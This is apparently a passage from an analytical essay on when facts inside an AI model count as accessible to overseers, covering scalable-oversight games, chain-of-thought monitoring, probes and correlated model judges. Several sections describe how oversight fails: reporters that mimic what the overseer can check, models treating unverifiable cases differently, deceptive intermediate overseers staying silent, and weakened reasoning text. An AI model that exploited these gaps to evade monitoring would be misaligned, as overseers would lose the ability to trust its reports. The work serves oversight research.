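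More work settles the slow patches, as it does the proof. The irreproducible patches are like the robot hand, because the engineer has no record of when the messages arrived. If somebody finds an old backup of the network traffic covering 50 of these patches, the engineer may be able to settle those 50. A logging tool installed today won't help her check any of these patches, because it can only record new messages.

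The tool could still help indirectly. Suppose it records the exact timing of messages for 300 new patches of the same kind, and she can replay each record in 20 hours. Replaying them all would take 6,000 hours of work and give her correct labels for timing faults, which she has never had before. She can use some of the labels to train a reporter and the rest to test it. If the reporter passes, she has more reason to trust its answers about the old patches.

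A reporter that predicts what she would find can also pass this test. It answers "fault" when a recording would show her one and "no fault" when there is no recording. She could make the test harder to pass by recording some patches without telling the model which. The reporter would then miss faults in patches it wrongly believed she couldn't check. But if it can recognize the old patches as old, it can still treat them differently.

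### Why accessibility need not grow

Better tools and bigger budgets let an overseer check more facts, but the model improves too. Suppose today's model has determined the status of 400 patches and the engineer can check 300 of them, or 75%. Her budget then grows to 8,600 hours, while a new model determines the status of all 1,000. She can now check 700 of the new model's results, but that is only 70%, and the number she can't check has risen from 100 to 300.

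*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes a similar balance for AI research. It defines the oversight gap as the oversight a research process needs minus the oversight it gets. Automation can narrow the gap by giving people better monitoring tools, or widen it by increasing how much they have to oversee. Even good tools may not narrow it, because an organization may decide they cost too much to use.

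### Measurements across the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseer and its opponent become more capable. They had 14 language models play four games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tries to stop a "Houdini". From the results they gave each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess and predict the overseer's chance of winning as

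p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G and E_H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent should win about 9% of the time. For general ability, they used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
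|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden villain among six players | Helps both, the overseer more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw inserted in a program | Helps both, the opponent more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Helps the overseer, hardly the opponent | 9.4% |

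The last column assumes a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one, with whatever number of links works best. This column is an extrapolation, because the weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart in general ability. The debate figure also looks better than it is, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

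The differences between the games may be more informative than the percentages. In Backdoor Code, more capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, but each working backdoor was no harder to spot. Engels and colleagues acknowledged that their games are much simpler than real oversight and that they had prompted the models to act deceptively. Winning also isn't quite the same as getting information, because an overseer in the wargame can win without learning what its opponent knows.

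*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to the checking criterion. Fifteen models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and judged one another's solutions without seeing the right answers. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, so the difference can't be explained by the weaker model having been tested on easier problems.

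A weak model's wrong solutions often contradict themselves, while a strong model may make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Zhou and colleagues used another model to search the solutions for surface errors and found fewer in those by stronger models, which supports this explanation.

Making the verifier more capable helped steadily on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematical problems, the verifier's accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which works badly when their own answer is wrong. The problems all had known answers, and no model was trying to deceive the verifier. An overseer facing a deceptive model might do worse.

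### A tool can be lost

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can have another model, called a monitor, read this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the reasoning text of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. The company judged Astra better aligned overall, but concluded that developers need ways of auditing models beyond reading their reasoning.

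The loss could spread to other developers. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent its design set. They feared other companies would take the approach further, until people could no longer follow their models' reasoning at all.

Whether more compute can make up for such a loss depends on its cause. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, write X for the prompt, Z for the reasoning text and Y for the property that the monitor wants to predict, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They prove that reading the text can raise the accuracy of even a perfect monitor by at most

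√(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X) is the information, in natural units, that the text adds to the prompt. If that information falls from 0.08 to 0.02, the largest possible gain falls from 40 percentage points to 20, and no amount of computing by the monitor can restore it.

A real monitor may also do worse than a perfect one. It may misread the reasoning and so fail to predict what the model will do, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. Or it may predict the output correctly but fail to recognize it as cheating, which they call elicitation error. More computing time or a more capable monitor can reduce elicitation error. Reducing the information gap requires a monitor that better understands the particular model it oversees, and using a copy of that model as the monitor eliminates the gap.

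An overseer may be able to regain some of the lost ability to monitor a model's reasoning, but only if the developer chooses to train for it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) deliberately made models' reasoning less useful to monitors, for example by training them to keep it short, and then restored much of that usefulness with further training. The method encourages the model to keep in its reasoning whatever bears on the output, without rewarding it for satisfying any particular monitor. It also improved monitoring of models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

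### When the assistants need checking too

If an overseer uses a copy of the model as its monitor, she also has to know whether the copy reports honestly. The same is true whenever she relies on model assistants. If assistant A tells her that a patch is sound, she has gained access to that fact only if she can tell whether A's report is honest. If she asks assistant B to check A, she has to know whether B's report is honest too.

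The regress ends if an assistant supplies something she can check herself, such as a failing test or a Lean proof. It can also end, with some uncertainty, if she can test a random sample of the assistants' answers. Suppose the assistants review the 400 slow patches, supply failing tests for 20 of the 40 faulty ones, and call the other 380 sound. If she spends her original 600 hours on these patches, she can confirm the 20 faults in 20 hours and check a random 29 of the 380 in the remaining 580. There is about a 20% chance that all 29 are sound, even though the assistants missed half of the faults.

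She has neither kind of evidence for the irreproducible patches. If A's and B's reports have only each other as support, Christiano's smallest closed set excludes both, just as it excluded the server logs and the monitoring tool.

Adding assistants helps less if they make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' errors on 568 forecasts and found an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three equally accurate forecasters reduces the variance of the error by only about 15% if the correlation is 0.77, compared with 53% if it is 0.2.

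Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. In one case, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. An engineer who used one Qwen model to check another would probably be overconfident in the result.

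Mistakes can also carry over from one stage of the work to the next. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of an AI agent that proposes a flawed measure of success. All later research that tries to improve the score inherits the flaw, and the volume of AI-written work leaves reviewers less time to find it.

A chain of gradually stronger overseers is meant to keep the capability gap at each step small. Engels and colleagues treat a chain as successful only if every link succeeds, so they multiply the links' chances of success. Suppose an overseer beats an equally capable opponent 91% of the time, and each extra point of general ability is worth one point in the game. Against a model 800 points more capable, the overseer succeeds 9% of the time in a single step. With four steps of 200 points, each link succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain 33%. If the overseer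 instead beats an equally capable opponent only half the time, the single step succeeds 1% of the time and the four-step chain 0.3%.

A chain therefore helps only if overseeing an equal is already fairly easy, and even then the chance of failure grows with each link. The calculation also treats the links as independent. If a deceptive intermediate model passes its check, it becomes the trusted overseer of the next model and may not report what it finds.

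## Cases on which the criteria disagree

Without a further condition, an overseer's ability to check an answer does not imply that the overseer can train a model to report it, and a probe's ability to read a fact does not imply that the model will act on it.

### Which criteria imply which

| A fact that passes | also passes | provided that | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Amplified judgment | the team can find the answer | One multiplication would confirm the factors of RSA-2048, but nobody can find them |
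| Amplified judgment | Checking | the evidence settles the question | A team can match the model's 30% estimate for an irreproducible patch without learning whether it failed |
| Checking | Trained reporting | somebody finds enough answers to use as labels | The factors of RSA-2048 again |
| Trained reporting | Usable information | the reports go beyond what the overseer knows | A report that repeats what her debugger found |
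| Trained reporting | Use | the model relied on the fact before this training | A fault pattern that the model learned from the labels |
| Probing | Usable information | the overseer has the activations, and the probe beats her best guess without them | A customer who sees only the model's text |
| Probing | Use | changing what the probe reads changes the output | The adding network described below |
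| Use | Probing | the probe suits the layer and the format | An exclusive-or, at a layer that still holds its two bits separately |
| Use | Trained reporting | labels can separate an honest reporter from a simulator | Faults in the irreproducible patches |

The third row covers only the particular fact the overseer checks. Labels on checkable facts don't ensure correct reports about other facts, because a human simulator can fit every label and still be wrong about the rest.

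A check can help with training even before anyone has an answer, because the trainer can reward any attempt that passes. This only works if the model sometimes succeeds. If one attempt in a million is right and the trainer can run only 1,000 checks, there is a 99.9% chance that she never gives a reward.

Probing and usable information are the most closely related pair. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a view in which a probe's performance estimates accessible information. On that view, a successful probe shows what an observer with the same rules and activations could learn.

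Whether a model can be trained to report a property is easy to confuse with whether it uses that property. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) points out that earlier studies tested whether developers could still fine-tune a model to use a property after an experimenter had tried to remove that property. This test doesn't establish whether the original model used the property.

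### A sum that the network ignores

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of information that a probe can read but the network doesn't use. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and doesn't depend on the other two.

For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers the sum of the first two inputs perfectly, so a researcher might conclude that the network adds them and then adds the third. But if she changes the first unit from 5 to 50, the output is still 9.

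Trained models can show the same separation, to a lesser degree, between what a probe finds and what affects the model's behaviour. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing the information that a probe finds and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. According to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), such work found that removing a property that probes read well doesn't necessarily lower performance much.

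In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into many separate features, then ranked the features once by how closely each matched the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

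Removing 16 features that appeared in both rankings changed 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that only the probe favoured changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. The features that only the probe favoured therefore had some effect, but less than half that of the shared ones. The gap was smaller (12.2% against 8.5%) when the team chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The experiment used one model and one probe, so the percentages may not hold for others.

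### Five cases

Suppose the overseer needs an answer today, can read the model's activations, and has records of similar cases. Under the amplified judgment criterion, she also has a team that may use the model for hints. Each case has some basis in published work, but the details of the hunch, the sale, the bilingual reviewer and the week-long proof are invented.

| Case | Checking | Amplified judgment | Trained reporting | Usable information | Probing | Use |
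|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for next year | No | Yes, as an estimate | Probably | Some | Probably not | No |
| Hunch without reasons | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-off sale | No | Yes, as an estimate | Nobody can confirm it | Nobody can measure it | Perhaps, as an estimate | Yes |
| Skill that needs a cue, asked without it | Yes | Yes, if the team matches the cued answers | Yes | None | Perhaps | No |
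| Answer after a week of reasoning, asked on the first day | Yes, once found | Perhaps, with a similar budget | Only with time to reason | None | No | No |

### A forecast for next year

Christiano left open whether a year-ahead forecast is accessible from a model trained on next-day forecasts. Climate models provide some evidence. *ACE2* (2024) describes an atmospheric model trained to predict only two six-hour steps ahead. Its developers fed its outputs back in as inputs for 81 simulated years, or about 118,000 steps. The model ran stably and responded to long-term influences on the climate, although its year-to-year variations were slightly too small. The evidence is limited because only 16 of the 81 years lay outside the training data, and simulating a realistic climate is easier than forecasting a particular year.

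The trained reporting criterion gives "probably", while the use criterion gives "no". The "no" seems right, since the model has no forecast for next year until somebody runs it forward. "Probably" may be too generous. *ACE2* reports training four copies of one version, one of which had much poorer skill than the other three. That copy could be identified because there were decades of data to compare it with.

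A model that does better on short-range checks can do worse at longer range. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) compares the original ACE2 with a successor that moves forward one day at a time. The successor's average forecast had 17% more error five days ahead on a standard measure of pressure patterns, but became more accurate than ACE2's after about a week. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a specially trained model beat the general model GLM-5.3 by 56.4 to 48.9 on short horizons but lost by 52.3 to 57.4 on long ones.

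A defender of trained reporting could answer that the overseer should test long forecasts on past years. This is a good answer for a model that has seen only data from before the test period. It is weaker for language models, which may have read about the events they are asked to predict. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this temporal leakage and describe many forms of it. They also warn that good test results may not carry over to real forecasting.

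### A hunch without reasons

Suppose a model judges whether mathematical conjectures are true but can't explain its verdicts. Mathematicians have since settled 100 of these conjectures, half of them true, and the model was right about 90. On conjectures like these, each verdict gives an observer an average of about 0.53 of the 1 bit she needs to know whether the conjecture is true. But she can't check the model's verdict on a new conjecture, so the information is accessible under the usable information criterion and inaccessible under the checking criterion.

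The "no" seems wrong, or at least wasteful, because people reasonably rely on an experienced doctor who can't fully explain a diagnosis. The verdict under amplified judgment is "disputed" because *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* raises doubt about whether a team could reproduce such intuitions.

A defender of checking has two good replies. The conjectures that mathematicians settle first are probably the easier ones, so the model could be right 90% of the time on those and no better than chance on the rest. The record may also be luck if the developers picked this model from many. Among 1,000 models that guess at random, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets its first ten verdicts right. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for a record of 90 out of 100, but the overseer still needs to know how many models the developers tried.

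### A sale that nobody can repeat

Suppose a model negotiating the sale of a company asks for £10 million and the buyer accepts. The question is whether the buyer would have paid £11 million. It has a definite answer because the buyer had privately set a limit, but the buyer told nobody and has since died.

Christiano's 2020 essay excludes such claims from checking because nobody can recreate the conditions, but the model may well have used an estimate of the answer. Christiano and colleagues noted that any agent that plans over long horizons has to consider, at least implicitly, what would happen if it acted differently. They expected this reasoning to be relatively easy to question when an AI system compares its own possible actions and much harder when it reasons about other agents weighing theirs, and the sale involves both kinds of reasoning.

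Suppose an experimenter finds the model's estimate of the buyer's limit, £10.5 million, and raises it to £12 million. The model's asking price then changes to £11.5 million. She has good evidence that the estimate affected the price, so the estimate counts as accessible under the use criterion but not under the checking criterion.

Here the "yes" misleads an owner who wants to know the buyer's limit, because the model may have relied on a false estimate. If the real limit was £13 million, an owner who read the estimate perfectly would still get the wrong answer to the question about £11 million. A defender of the use criterion can reply that the criterion was meant to explain the model's action. An auditor who asks why the model settled for £10 million needs to know the estimate whether or not it was right.

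Records of other sales might show that the model's estimates are usually close. That would be a reason to trust its estimates on average, but it couldn't show whether this one is close.

### A skill that needs a cue

Suppose a model reviews an engineer's quick patches and, like the bilingual system in *Towards formalizing universality*, answers differently in Spanish and English. It identifies every fault when asked in Spanish but always answers "no fault" when asked in English. The engineer asks only in English.

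The model's English answers never vary, so they give her no usable information. What it knows about the faults also has no effect on those answers. But she could probably train it to answer correctly in English with very few labels, since it already has the skill. A probe might work too, as probes did on the "quirky" models.

A result of no usable information seems wrong as a description of the model, because changing the language of the question would reveal every fault. The measure describes the data the overseer has, and it rises to the full 0.469 bits per patch once she adds the Spanish answers, but this helps only if she knows which cue to try. If the cue appears in one of every 10,000 prompts, a random test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it.

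Amplified judgment is more demanding here. The team has to match the beliefs ascribed to the model in Spanish as well as in English, so knowing only as much as the English answers show isn't enough.

### An answer after a week of reasoning

An engineer asks a model whether a conjecture is true, and the model answers that it doesn't know. After working on the problem for a week, it gives her a Lean proof, which her computer checks in a minute. OpenAI's reported Navier–Stokes proof is a real example of an answer that required a very long computation.

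The checking criterion counts the conjecture as accessible if someone finds the proof. On Monday, a probe would have found no answer, and the model couldn't have relied on one. The engineer would therefore be wrong to treat the criterion's verdict as evidence that the model had hidden the answer on Monday. A defender of the criterion can fairly reply that it concerns only what the engineer can obtain, and that a proof is just as good if the model found it after Monday.

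After the week is over, the engineer could also train the model to answer "true" to this conjecture immediately, but success would show only that the model can memorize the result. To show that it can get such answers quickly, she would have to test it on conjectures it hasn't already spent a week on.

### Which errors matter for which purpose

The main risk in choosing training labels is accepting wrong answers, since mistaken labels favour a human simulator. As a rough guide, Christiano and colleagues said that if an honest reporter needs 10,000 examples, the error rate has to be well below 1 in 10,000. By this standard, an engineer who needs all 300 of her labels can't have even one mistake among them, and relying on a hunch that is right 90% of the time would give her about 30 mistakes.

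The engineer can tolerate rejecting some correct labels. Christiano and colleagues suggested penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that it is worse than an alternative, and training an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken. They also suggested looking for the few examples that most influence the reporter, then discarding them or relabelling them more carefully. But if the engineer discards every difficult patch, she can't use the remaining labels to detect a reporter that predicts only what she would find in two hours. Checking suits her purpose best, as long as she spends part of her budget on hard cases.

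If an auditor is looking for hidden abilities in a finished model, the more serious error is to miss one, so she should try many cues, brief training, probes and long reasoning times, and accept some false alarms. If she wants to show that the model concealed a fact, she has to avoid false accusations. She then needs evidence that the fact was present when the model answered and affected its answer, not just that the fact can be read from the model.

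Probes can also give an auditor false reassurance. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features that only their probe favoured, the probe's reading shifted by 24%. Removing the shared features shifted it by 5%, although those features had more effect on the model's answers. A developer who changed a model until a probe stopped raising an alarm might therefore have changed the probe's reading more than the model's behaviour.

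Someone arguing that a training scheme is safe has a harder task, because one missed fact could defeat the argument. She needs reason to believe that overseers can get every fact the model might use against them, including facts it uses only after a cue or a week of reasoning. Of these criteria, only amplified judgment, in the form of ascription universality, is designed to support a claim this broad. In the discussion of *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano gave the example of a computation that proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor. A universal overseer would know about the backdoor if it was going to work.

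He acknowledged that a computation might still fool the overseer by luck, if it relied on an assumption that seemed silly but turned out to be true. Developers who search through enough computations may find one like this, so the safety argument has to cover the search as well as the model it selects. Wrongly treating a fact as inaccessible is less dangerous for this purpose, but an overseer who rejects every hunch she can't explain may lose out to a competitor who uses such hunches.
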